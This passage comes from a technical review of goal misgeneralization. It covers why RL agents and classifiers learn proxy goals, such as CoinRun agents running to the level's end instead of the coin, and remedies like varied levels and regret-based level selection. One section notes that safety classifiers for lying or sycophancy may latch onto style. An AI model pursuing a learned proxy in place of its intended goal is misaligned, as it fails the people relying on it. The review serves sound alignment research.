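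In that claim, "confounding variable" means the correlated proxy. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) applies the term to the brake light, but also calls the hazard on the road the hidden confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the term in the same two ways. In statistics, the light is one of the two correlated variables, and only the hazard is a confounder, because it makes the driver brake and so turns on the light.

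### The strict definition

Confounding is relative to an exposure (the thing someone might change) and an outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, write Y_a for the outcome that would follow if the exposure A were set to a. There is no confounding given background variables S if Y_a is independent of A among cases with the same S.

On a causal graph, a back-door path is a path from the exposure to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the exposure. In the barometer graph, reading ← air pressure → storm is a back-door path, and holding the air pressure fixed blocks it. If S blocks every back-door path, the calculation from the barometer example works in general:

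P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ_s P(Y | A = a, S = s) × P(S = s)

If a back-door path stays open, the correlation between exposure and outcome is generally a biased estimate of the effect.

VanderWeele and Shpitser note that statisticians agree on what confounding is but not on what makes a single variable a confounder. They propose that a variable is a confounder if it belongs to some minimal set of background variables sufficient to remove the confounding. The proxy is the exposure, so it can't be a confounder of its own effect.

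The choice of exposure also matters in a dispute over the driving example. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object that de Haan and colleagues' experiments contain no true confounders. They take everything the expert responds to as the exposure. Since all of it is in the data, the expert's response to a situation is the same whether the situation arose naturally or someone set it up: P(action | do(state)) = P(action | state). They blame the failures on limited data, or on networks that cannot represent the expert's policy, and say that feedback makes the failures worse. For example, if the learner touches the brake by accident, the light turns on, which leads the learner to brake more.

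If the exposure is the light alone, de Haan and colleagues are right. Drivers are usually braking when the light is on, but switching it on by hand would not make them brake. Conditioning on the view of the road blocks the back-door path, and a network could learn to ignore the light if the recordings had enough informative moments, such as when a hazard has just appeared and the light is still off. The recordings do contain some of these. Spencer and colleagues similarly say that plain copying recovers the expert's behaviour given unlimited data that cover every situation.

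### CoinRun has an empty cell

In CoinRun, the natural exposure is what the agent does, and the outcome is the reward. There is a back-door path between them:

actions ← screen ← layout → coin → reward

The agent has no memory and sees only the screen, so once the screen is fixed, its choice of action cannot depend on anything else about the level, which blocks the path. The agent also tries out its own moves, whereas an imitation learner only watches an expert. Running to the end would earn the reward in those levels whoever steered the character, so what the agent learns there about the effect of its actions is unbiased.

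One can also treat the position of the wall as the exposure. If the program places the wall and the coin separately, there is a back-door path from the wall through the layout and the coin to the reward. This is confounding in the strict sense, but the coin is visible, so one could block the path by holding its position fixed. That would require knowing the reward for reaching the wall when the coin is elsewhere, which no training level provides.

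The same gap appears if we compare two rules that could have produced the training rewards.

| Situation | Training levels | Reward if the rule pays for the coin | Reward if the rule pays for reaching the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character runs to the end, coin is there | All completed levels | 10 | 10 |
| Character runs to the end, coin is elsewhere and untouched | None | 0 | 10 |
| Character goes to the coin, which is not at the end | None | 10 | 0 |

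Both rules predict every training reward equally well, so no number of training levels can change the odds between them. An agent that learns one goal and not the other must do so because of its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer a reward function from behaviour and several often fit.

This is a failure of overlap. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, lists overlap and the absence of unmeasured confounding as separate assumptions, and warns that without overlap, data cannot support valid causal conclusions even if there is no confounding.

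Overlap can fail because a combination of values is impossible or because it happens not to occur in the sample. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* illustrates the impossible kind with people born without a uterus, who cannot have a hysterectomy, and calls such cases a fundamental limit on what anyone can identify. CoinRun's training levels are also the impossible kind, because the program always puts the coin at the end.

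Suppose instead that the program put the coin elsewhere in one level in a million. A set of 100,000 levels would still have about a 90% chance of containing no such level, so the agent's data would probably look the same. But generating more levels would eventually produce one. *Positivity* (2022) similarly shows that the same cells in a table can be necessarily empty for one target population and empty by chance for another.

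De Haan and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to find the causes of the expert's actions without intervening. In one control task, each input variable carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action. After they accounted for the previous state and action, no variable, including the true causes, carried more than 0.03 bits. The previous state and action fully determined much of the current state, so almost no variation was left to compare. The researchers had measured the confounder, but this lack of overlap made adjusting for it useless.

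### When the common cause is hidden

Hidden confounding is a different problem. Suppose that on days when someone wears shorts, they buy ice cream 90% of the time if it's sunny and 25% of the time if it isn't. A model has records of their clothes and purchases but not of the weather. If 90% of shorts days are sunny, the model should predict ice cream on a shorts day with probability 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 83.5%. If only half of them are sunny, the correct probability is 57.5%.

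Some researchers use this example to argue that more varied data will not fix a model that isn't given the weather. Their formula weights the 90% and the 25% by the shares of all days that are sunny and not sunny. But the probability of ice cream given shorts depends on P(sun | shorts), the share of shorts days that are sunny. Weighting by P(sun) gives P(ice cream | do(shorts)), the probability of ice cream if someone made the person wear shorts whatever the weather.

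Suppose the person wears shorts on 90% of sunny days and 10% of other days in each of two places with different climates.

| | Half of all days sunny | One day in ten sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shorts days that are sunny | 90% | 50% |
| P(ice cream given shorts) | 83.5% | 57.5% |
| P(ice cream given do(shorts)) | 57.5% | 31.5% |

The gap between the last two rows is confounding in the strict sense. If wearing shorts has no effect on buying ice cream, the person in the sunnier place still buys it on 83.5% of days with shorts and 31.5% of days without them.

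The argument's conclusion still holds after the correction, because P(sun | shorts) also varies with the climate. A model trained on equal numbers of days from both places would predict a 76.6% chance of sun on shorts days, which is too low for one place and too high for the other. Including data from the place where people will use the model is therefore not enough to make its predictions accurate there.

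The correction does change when we should expect the model to fail. For someone who wears shorts only in the sun, the right prediction is 90% in any climate. But two equally sunny towns with different dress codes can need different predictions. Learning the causal effect wouldn't give the model one number that works everywhere either, because P(ice cream | do(shorts)) also differs between the two places. Only the 90% and 25% rates stay the same, and the model needs some information about the weather to use them.

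Critics object that a neural network could infer an unseen common cause, the weather, from the way shorts, sunscreen and ice cream occur together. Proponents reply that a network trained on fixed records can guess at such variables but can't determine which guesses are right without labels or interventions.

Both sides are partly right, because inferring the hidden variable helps, but only as much as the available clues allow. Suppose the records also show sunscreen, which the person buys on 80% of sunny days and 1% of other days, whatever they wear. On shorts days with sunscreen, the right predictions for the two places are 89.9% and 89.2%, so the climate hardly matters. On shorts days without it, they are 66.9% and 35.9%, which is further apart than when sunscreen wasn't recorded. Predicting well is also easier than knowing what would happen if someone handed out shorts, because the records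 alone may fit several causal graphs.

None of this applies to CoinRun, where both the coin and the wall are visible whenever the character is near the end of a training level.

### Confounding that the agent creates

Reinforcement learning can also produce confounding in the strict sense. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal. A signal at the start shows which goal is correct. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each step.

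A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so its location soon reveals what the signal was and it no longer needs to remember it. The graph of its behaviour is:

location ← first move ← signal → reward for each goal

While the agent keeps to its usual paths, being at the green goal always earns the point. If someone placed the agent there regardless of the signal, it could gain or lose the point. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the agent's own policy links its location to the signal. When they added ice that pushed agents off their usual paths, the agents could no longer reliably choose the correct goal.

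Suau and colleagues contrast this with Langosco and colleagues, who built the correlation into the training environment. In Suau's maze, the agent could always take the unusual paths, but it stopped taking them as it settled into a habit. More varied experience can therefore help without changing the maze. An algorithm that also learned from old attempts coped with the ice when it stored the last 100,000 steps, but did worse with only 10,000. An algorithm that learned only from recent attempts kept its performance when random moves replaced 20% of the agent's actions, though random moves were not enough in another environment.

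Random moves would not have the same benefit in CoinRun, because they cannot change where the coin is.

### Different problems, different remedies

The table applies these distinctions to the examples above and to two cases from the previous section.

| Case | Is the common cause hidden from the learner? | Do the data separate the proxy from the target? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorts and ice cream | Yes, the weather | Yes, but nothing marks which days were sunny | Weather records or an experiment |
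| Brake light | No, the road is in view | Only at rare moments | More such moments, or changing the light |
| Two-goal maze | Yes, once the agent forgets the signal | Rarely, after the agent forms a habit | More varied paths |
| Partner and spheres | Yes, the correct order | Almost never | Partners that make mistakes |
| Tag on search questions | No, the question is in the text | No | Mathematics problems with the tag |
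| CoinRun | No | No | Levels with the coin elsewhere |

Statistical methods for hidden confounding would not help with the last two. One such method uses an instrument, a variable that affects the exposure but has no other connection with the outcome. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* uses events from several steps earlier as instruments. In a simulation of airline ticket pricing with hidden operating costs, plain copying earned little more than random actions, while the method with instruments came closest to the expert. In CoinRun, nothing that varies between training levels moves the coin away from the end, so there is no suitable instrument.

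Asking people better questions has a similar limit. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, an agent carries a glass of water, which ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. The recorded agents usually stop at the goal, so calm water seems to earn the reward. Chen and colleagues choose the recordings from which they expect to learn the most about the reward and ask a person to rank them. On a version of the task with lava, this raised the average score from 8.70 to 17.65 over five runs, though the statistical evidence across their tasks was modest. The method can only choose among existing recordings, so it depends on some of them showing the agent stopping in the wrong place.

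## What decides which of two correlated goals is learned?

In CoinRun's training levels, going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward, yet agents trained with different random seeds all ran to the end. The causal graph does not explain this preference. It must come from the learner's inductive bias or from what the learner had learned before training on those levels.

### Two goals in one object

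Brown and Young studied both influences in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in random 8-by-8 mazes. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the shape and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. "Go to red things" and "go to crosses" earned the same reward in every maze, because the cross was the only red thing there.

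Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 goals, which combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They then trained eight copies of each agent further, each on a different red or black object, which gave 96 more agents, or 108 in all. In the tests, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each pair. Adding one new colour and two new shapes gave 24 test objects and 276 pairs.

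Training never required a choice between two goals, so the agents might have behaved erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess players have ratings:

P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often 89.7% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B and B to C would therefore usually prefer A to C. The 89.7% figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

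Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature, such as red, shows how much an agent favours that feature. After one stage of training, agents usually favoured shape over colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, whereas the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. The cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest. Black was also the colour of the walls, so agents with black goals relied on shape.

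Earlier training also affected which features the agent valued. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, although the second stage contained neither. When the goals in the two stages shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that had learned to reach a red object of another shape before training on the red cross came to value crosses much less than an agent that trained on the red cross from scratch.

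That comparison is a problem for the confounding account. Both agents trained on mazes containing a red cross, and the same causal graph describes those mazes in both cases. The agents learned different goals in those mazes because they had different histories.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on, by simulating a learner with 10 adjustable numbers in place of the real network's 4.8 million. The method works as follows:

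1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, with one entry for each of four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross.
2. Give the simulated learner ten numbers, w, called latent variables. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw. The matrix S sets how quickly the learner comes to value each feature, and how far training on one feature affects the value of others.
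3. Turn the value into behaviour. In a maze with one object, the learner reaches it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v).
4. Simulate training by adjusting w in small steps that increase p + τh(p). Here h(p) is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half, and the number τ sets how much it counts. This second term stops the value from growing without limit.
5. For a second stage of training, start from the w that the first stage produced and repeat step 4 with the new goal.
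6. Predict the choice between two test objects A and B. The probabilities of reaching A, B and neither are in the proportions e^(value of A), e^(value of B) and 1.
7. Compare these predictions with the real agents' choices, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. A single set of 57 numbers serves all 298 agents.

When the goal is the only object in the maze, each adjustment in step 4 is proportional to:

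(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

The last factor depends only on S and the goal's own features, so training pushes w in one fixed direction. The first factor reaches zero when v = 1/τ, and learning stops there.

An invented example shows why this produces the effects of history. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect each other, w starts at zero, and learning stops when the goal's value reaches 2.

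| Training goals, in order | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After training on the red diamond, the learner already gives a red cross a value of 1, because it is red. The second stage adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross, and leaves the value of diamond at 1. With a blue diamond and a red cross, which have no feature in common, all four features would end at 1 in either order. Similarly, the order of training strongly affected the real agents only when the two goals shared a feature.

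The fitted model learns some features faster than others, with relative learning rates of 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. The rate for red lies between those for cross and diamond, which fits the different preferences of the agents trained on a red cross and a red diamond. Features also affect each other in the model. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, though no agent trained on a circle.

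When fitted to all the agents, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of the pairs that were not near-ties. A version that used only the last training goal was right in 77.3% of them, so earlier goals also matter. A version that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87.1%, so most of the effect of history came from which goals an agent had trained on. The model's average error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 when it predicted agents whose training histories were left out of the fit. Choosing uniformly at random among A, B and neither gave an error of 0.368.

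The experiments used one network design, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complicated goals.

### Why did colour win in the other maze?

Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it then chose a yellow gem over a red line. The experiments differ in several ways that could affect the result.

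| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze size in squares | 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 | 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 |
| Agent's view in pixels | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
| Training goal | Yellow line | Mainly a yellow or white line | 12 coloured shapes |
| Colour channels in the goal | Two | Two for yellow, three for white | One for red or blue, none for black |
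| Seeds per training set-up | Several | 100 or more | One |

In the largest of the original mazes, an object covered only one to four coloured pixels when it was visible at all, so it had hardly any shape to recognize. In the mazes with coloured shapes, each square was 16 pixels across. Poor visibility cannot fully explain the preference for the gem, however, because the preference remained when Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the shapes visible.

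The number of colour channels in which the goal appears may also matter. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, so the goal appeared only in the red channel. They expected these agents to follow shape and choose a yellow line over a red gem, since both objects appear in that channel. Instead, the agents split roughly evenly between the two, which the researchers could not explain, but colour had a smaller advantage than it did in agents trained on the yellow line.

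The shapes also differed. A line may be a weak feature for these networks, as the diamond was for Brown and Young's. Neither group tested the differences between the experiments one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The two results conflict only if they are read as general claims about colour and shape, rather than as claims about particular colours, shapes and networks.

Which goal an agent learns depends partly on chance, through the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the particular training mazes. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. Inductive bias made that preference rare, but anyone who had trained only that agent would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the method. Brown and Young used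 one seed per agent, so they can show average tendencies across many agents but not how often a single set-up produces an exception.

### A ranking of features in text

Researchers found a similar ranking in 2026 when they trained text classifiers based on the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The two classes of training text always differed in two ways. For example, one classifier was trained to separate Spanish code from English prose. When the researchers tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

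They used 37 features, such as language, tone, capital letters and whether a passage makes false claims. These gave 663 usable pairs. Each pair can be correlated in two ways (Spanish can go with code or with prose), so there were 1,326 contests. The margin of a contest was the average log-odds in favour of one feature over the other on the two kinds of mixed passage. The researchers could predict it by giving each feature a single number, its strength:

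margin of F over G ≈ strength of F − strength of G

This has the same form as the scores in the maze experiments. The researchers tested it by estimating the strengths from all pairs but one and predicting the remaining pair. They did this for fine-tuned language models, in which training adjusts the whole model, and for probes, which are simple linear classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input and leave the model unchanged.

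| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the margins explained (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Correct prediction of the winner | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If F beats G and G beats H, F also beats H | 98.4% | 99.7% |

For probes, a short calculation explains why one number per feature works so well. Suppose F shifts the model's activity by +f or −f, and G shifts it by +g or −g. A probe trained to separate +f + g from −f − g learns the direction f + g. A mixed passage with activity f − g then gets the score:

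(f − g) · (f + g) = |f|² − |g|²

The probe follows whichever feature shifts the activity more, by a margin equal to the difference between the two features' strengths. This explanation fit fine-tuned models less well. Their ranking of the features agreed only partly with the probes' ranking (rank correlation 0.63), so a feature's strength depends on the learning method as well as the text.

Language and leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Both affect the whole passage. Lying, harmful advice, references to being an AI, and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest, though harmful advice became more competitive in a model with 27 billion parameters. If the examples of lying used to train a safety classifier also differ from the honest ones in style, the classifier may well learn to detect the style.

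Assigning each feature a fixed strength sometimes fails to predict which one a model will learn. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to detect mood. When the training passages were instead confident and sad or hedged and happy, it learned to detect confidence. The same two features competed both times, so the change must have come from how they were paired. The researchers found several other reversals, including one between sycophancy and hedging, but could not determine the cause. Almost all of them occurred in fine-tuning.

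Fine-tuning was also unpredictable when two features were about equally strong. In about 40% of these runs, the trained model gave the same answer to nearly every passage. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned model rely on it more, but barely affected probes.

An AI system ran most of the experiments, and the human author did not review the code in detail. The author thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The biggest worry was the process that generated the passages. The main contests also involved classifiers, which do not pursue goals. In a smaller test, models trained to behave differently on the two classes, such as cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other, followed the same winning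 feature whenever the strengths were far apart.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. When two goals always coincide in training, they are equally predictive, so only availability can favour one over the other.

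To study a feature's predictiveness and availability separately, the researchers created artificial data from a core feature and a shortcut feature. Each was a number whose sign matched the correct label with a chosen probability. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor before mixing both numbers into the network's input. When each sign was right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the shortcut. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even when its sign was right only 85% of the time. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear ones.

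Size had a similar effect in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the label. It favoured the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour predicted the label better. In photographs of birds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved the network's accuracy on birds shown against an unusual background.

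Availability would be a circular explanation if the only evidence that a feature is highly available were that networks overuse it. Changing a feature's size in the images and then measuring how much the network relies on it avoids this problem. But size could not have predicted the results in Brown and Young's mazes, where an object's colour and shape occupied the same pixels.

### Shortcuts and learning speed

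Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer a mathematical explanation of why some features dominate. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures, for each pair of inputs, how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. From the kernel one can calculate a set of patterns across the data, called eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. In a very wide network trained to reduce squared error, the error in each pattern shrinks separately:

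error at time t = initial error × e^(−ηλt)

Here λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and η is the learning rate. With η = 1, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 4 has about 2% of its error left at time 1, while a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1 has 37% left.

Lim and colleagues define a feature as one of these eigenfunctions, though the word can have other meanings. They analysed a linear network trained on clustered data in which most examples shared a shortcut. Larger clusters produced larger eigenvalues, so the network learned the shortcut first.

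The shortcut also kept its advantage after training. In their simplest case, where the directions to the cluster centres are at right angles, the size of the final weight on a cluster's direction is:

weight = πm / (V + πm²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. If m = 1 and V = 0.5, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. With no variance, both would get a weight of 1. Lim and colleagues note that Hermann and colleagues assumed little variance in their theory, which would hide this effect.

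Other researchers had blamed shortcuts mainly on training's tendency to push examples as far as possible from the boundary between classes. Lim and colleagues showed that, with a strong penalty against this tendency, a linear network learns the same boundary as it would from training on squared error. That boundary still favours the larger clusters, so the tendency cannot be the only cause of shortcuts.

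They also tested ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on photographs of birds and faces. Labels based on the shortcut matched the leading eigenfunctions better than the correct labels did. However, the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's predictions, so this did not test whether eigenfunctions can identify a shortcut in advance.

This explanation applies most directly when some training examples contradict the shortcut. In CoinRun, none do, so "near the coin" and "near the wall" are the same pattern across the training data and have the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues alone therefore cannot explain why the agent ran to the end of the level. A full explanation must also cover how the network extends that pattern to levels where the coin and the wall are apart.

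### Mixtures of goals

An agent need not settle on one of the two goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment in which they could specify some goals to the agent explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often hard to explain. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, like unintended instructions, and call this implicit goal conditioning.

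The same thing could underlie the scores in the maze experiments. An agent that reaches the red object first in 70 of 100 mazes may be choosing at random with those odds, or it may always go to the red object in some layouts and always to the other object in the rest.

A maze's layout can even make a single goal look like a mixture of goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object along the way about 20% of the time, so they counted an 80% preference as a full one. Running the agent many times in the same maze would help to show whether chance affects its choice. If it always makes the same choice, changing one detail of the maze at a time could reveal what the choice depends on.

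## Does varying the training environment remove the proxy goal?

If an agent runs to the end of the level because the coin was always there in training, then putting some coins elsewhere should teach it to go for the coin instead. The confounding account predicts this, and most experiments support the prediction. However, how much variation an agent needs differs widely between environments, and the causal graph does not explain why.

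### How much variation is enough?

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the percentage of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. At 2%, the agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and higher percentages helped further. The coin was still at the end of the other 98% of levels, so its position remained very strongly correlated with the end of the level. But the training levels now had some overlap, because the agent sometimes reached the end of a level and found no coin there.

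Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions during training. When they placed coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level, the trained agent could collect coins anywhere in new levels.

In the maze, agents kept using location as a proxy until the goal's position varied over quite a large region. Langosco and colleagues placed the goal at random within a region in the upper right corner and made the region larger for some agents than for others. Agents trained with larger regions did better on fully random mazes. With a small region, an agent could still do well by going to the corner first and looking for the goal from there. The display may also matter, because CoinRun's screen scrolls with the character, so a coin near the end looks much like a coin anywhere else. A maze fits on one screen, so a goal in a new place appears where the agent has never seen one. Neither group tested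 whether the display makes a difference.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of frequency over a wider range, mixing distinguishing levels into the training set at rates from 0.001% to 10%. The table compares their results for ordinary training, which samples levels at random from a fixed mixture, with those of the other experiments.

| Environment | Variation in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
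| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Random coin in 2% of levels | Much less goal misgeneralization |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level | Agent collects coins anywhere |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Goal anywhere in a region near the corner | Location remains a proxy until the region is quite large |
| Cheese in the corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Random cheese in some mazes | Agent needs about 10% |
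| Keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | More keys than chests in some mazes | Agent needs about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese and dish apart in some mazes | Agent needs about 1% |
| Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues | Episodes of 100 steps instead of 25 | Agent behaves almost like one trained on 200 steps |

Variation also helped in the keys-and-chests environment and in Monster Gridworld, where no common cause links the two goals. These results therefore fit the simpler explanation, that training did not cover certain situations, just as well as they fit the confounding account.

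### Why a small loss is sometimes enough

Suppose the coin is in a random place in a share p of CoinRun's training levels, and a policy that ignores the coin still runs into it in a share b of those levels. The policy loses nothing in the other levels, so its average loss per episode is:

10 × p × (1 − b)

With p = 0.02 and b = 0.5, the loss is 0.1, or 1% of the reward available. This value of b is realistic because Armstrong and colleagues' simple baseline policy got 55.5% of randomly placed coins.

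In the maze with cheese in the corner, the reward is 1, so the corresponding loss is p × (1 − b). If the cheese is in a random place in 5% of mazes (p = 0.05) and the mouse meets it by luck in a fifth of those (b = 0.2), a mouse that always goes to the corner loses 4% of the reward. That is four times the proportional loss in CoinRun, but randomizing 5% of mazes is still less than the 10% or so that the agents needed.

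A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues explains how a proxy can survive such losses. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy within some margin ε of the best, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. If the share of distinguishing levels is no more than ε, this policy is within the margin, so training could stop there. The theorem does not determine which policy within the margin training will find.

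Longer training should reduce the margin, and it helped a little. With the cheese and dish apart in 0.1% of mazes, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. When they were apart less often, agents trained for 1,500 million steps still did worse than most of those trained for 200 million steps on specially selected mazes.

A shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation either. In keys and chests, the agents trained for 400 million steps, in episodes of at most 128 steps. An agent that saw extra keys in 1% of its mazes therefore had at least 31,000 episodes in which collecting every key wasted time, and it still collected too many.

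The dish experiment provides the clearest evidence that the reward an agent loses by pursuing the wrong goal does not alone determine which goal it learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed only how many times the dish appeared in the agent's input, so ignoring the cheese lost the agent the same amount of reward each time. When the dish appeared once, like the cheese, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing mazes. Extra copies of the dish made training much more likely to produce the wrong goal. The learner's inductive bias therefore affects how much variation it needs.

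How much an agent must change its behavior to reach the intended goal may also matter. A character running through a CoinRun level often passes close to the coin, so it may need only one extra jump to get it. A mouse that learns to go to the cheese may have to take a different route from the start. This could make the better policy harder for the mouse to discover by trial and error, though the experiments do not isolate this effect.

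### Choosing levels by regret

If useful levels are rare, a training program can look for them and use them more often. The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested selects levels by regret, the difference between the best expected reward possible in a level and the expected reward of the current policy:

regret = best possible reward − reward of the current policy

For a mouse that always goes to the corner and misses the cheese elsewhere, the values are:

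| Maze | Best possible reward | Mouse's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, within reach | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 mazes have the cheese outside the corner and within reach. A program that trained the mouse on the 200 mazes with the highest regret would include all 100, so going to the corner would be a mistake in half of the training mazes instead of 1%. Once the mouse learned to go to the cheese, its regret in those mazes would fall and the program would select others.

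Choosing the mazes with the lowest reward would not work, because a mouse also gets no reward when the cheese is walled off. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it, in most runs about 80% of the selected mazes were unsolvable, and the agents did badly even with the cheese in the corner.

A policy that minimizes its worst-case regret is called a minimax regret policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that such a policy cannot misgeneralize within the set of levels available to the selecting program. In outline:

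1. Assume the policy can see everything about a level. Some policy then does as well as possible in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
2. If training finds a policy within ε of that minimum, its regret is at most ε for any mixture of levels the program could select.
3. The deployment levels are one such mixture, so the policy's average reward there is within ε of the best possible.

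This guarantee holds no matter how rare the distinguishing levels were initially, and ordinary training doesn't provide it. But the guarantee requires a program that can find the levels with the highest regret.

The researchers tested two practical versions. One, robust prioritized level replay, samples new levels from the original mixture, estimates the regret in each, and keeps the 4,096 highest-scoring levels to train on. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits, such as moving a wall, to the levels it keeps and re-estimates the regret. In the main experiments, the edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

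When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of mazes, the agent learned to go to the cheese under both versions, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the true maximum reward for each level, calculated with a path-finding algorithm. It then prevented goal misgeneralization in all three environments, even when only 0.001% of the original levels were distinguishing.

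For most tasks, nobody can calculate the true maximum. The more realistic method tested estimated it as the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in a level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. An agent rarely does well by chance in a maze with few chests, so the estimated maximum was too low and hid the agent's mistakes. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a better estimate that consistently improved existing methods of this kind, so this problem may become less serious.

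The method also made training take nearly twice as long, because the program must try out levels to estimate the regret. Some agents still missed the cheese when it was in particular squares of a maze they could otherwise handle. The reward must also be correct in the rare levels, where designers are least likely to have checked it.

If the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels, neither version could find one. ACCEL succeeded in this case only when the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random place or changed the numbers of keys and chests. They did not have to specify the proxy, but they did have to make the position of the cheese adjustable.

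### Asking a person which goal is right

Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity with almost no new information about the reward. Their agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without reward, moving mainly to the right and recording the first 50 steps of each.

The algorithm compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One gave a high score for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin. A person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each function and choose the correct function, which provides a single bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

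| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without the human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% |

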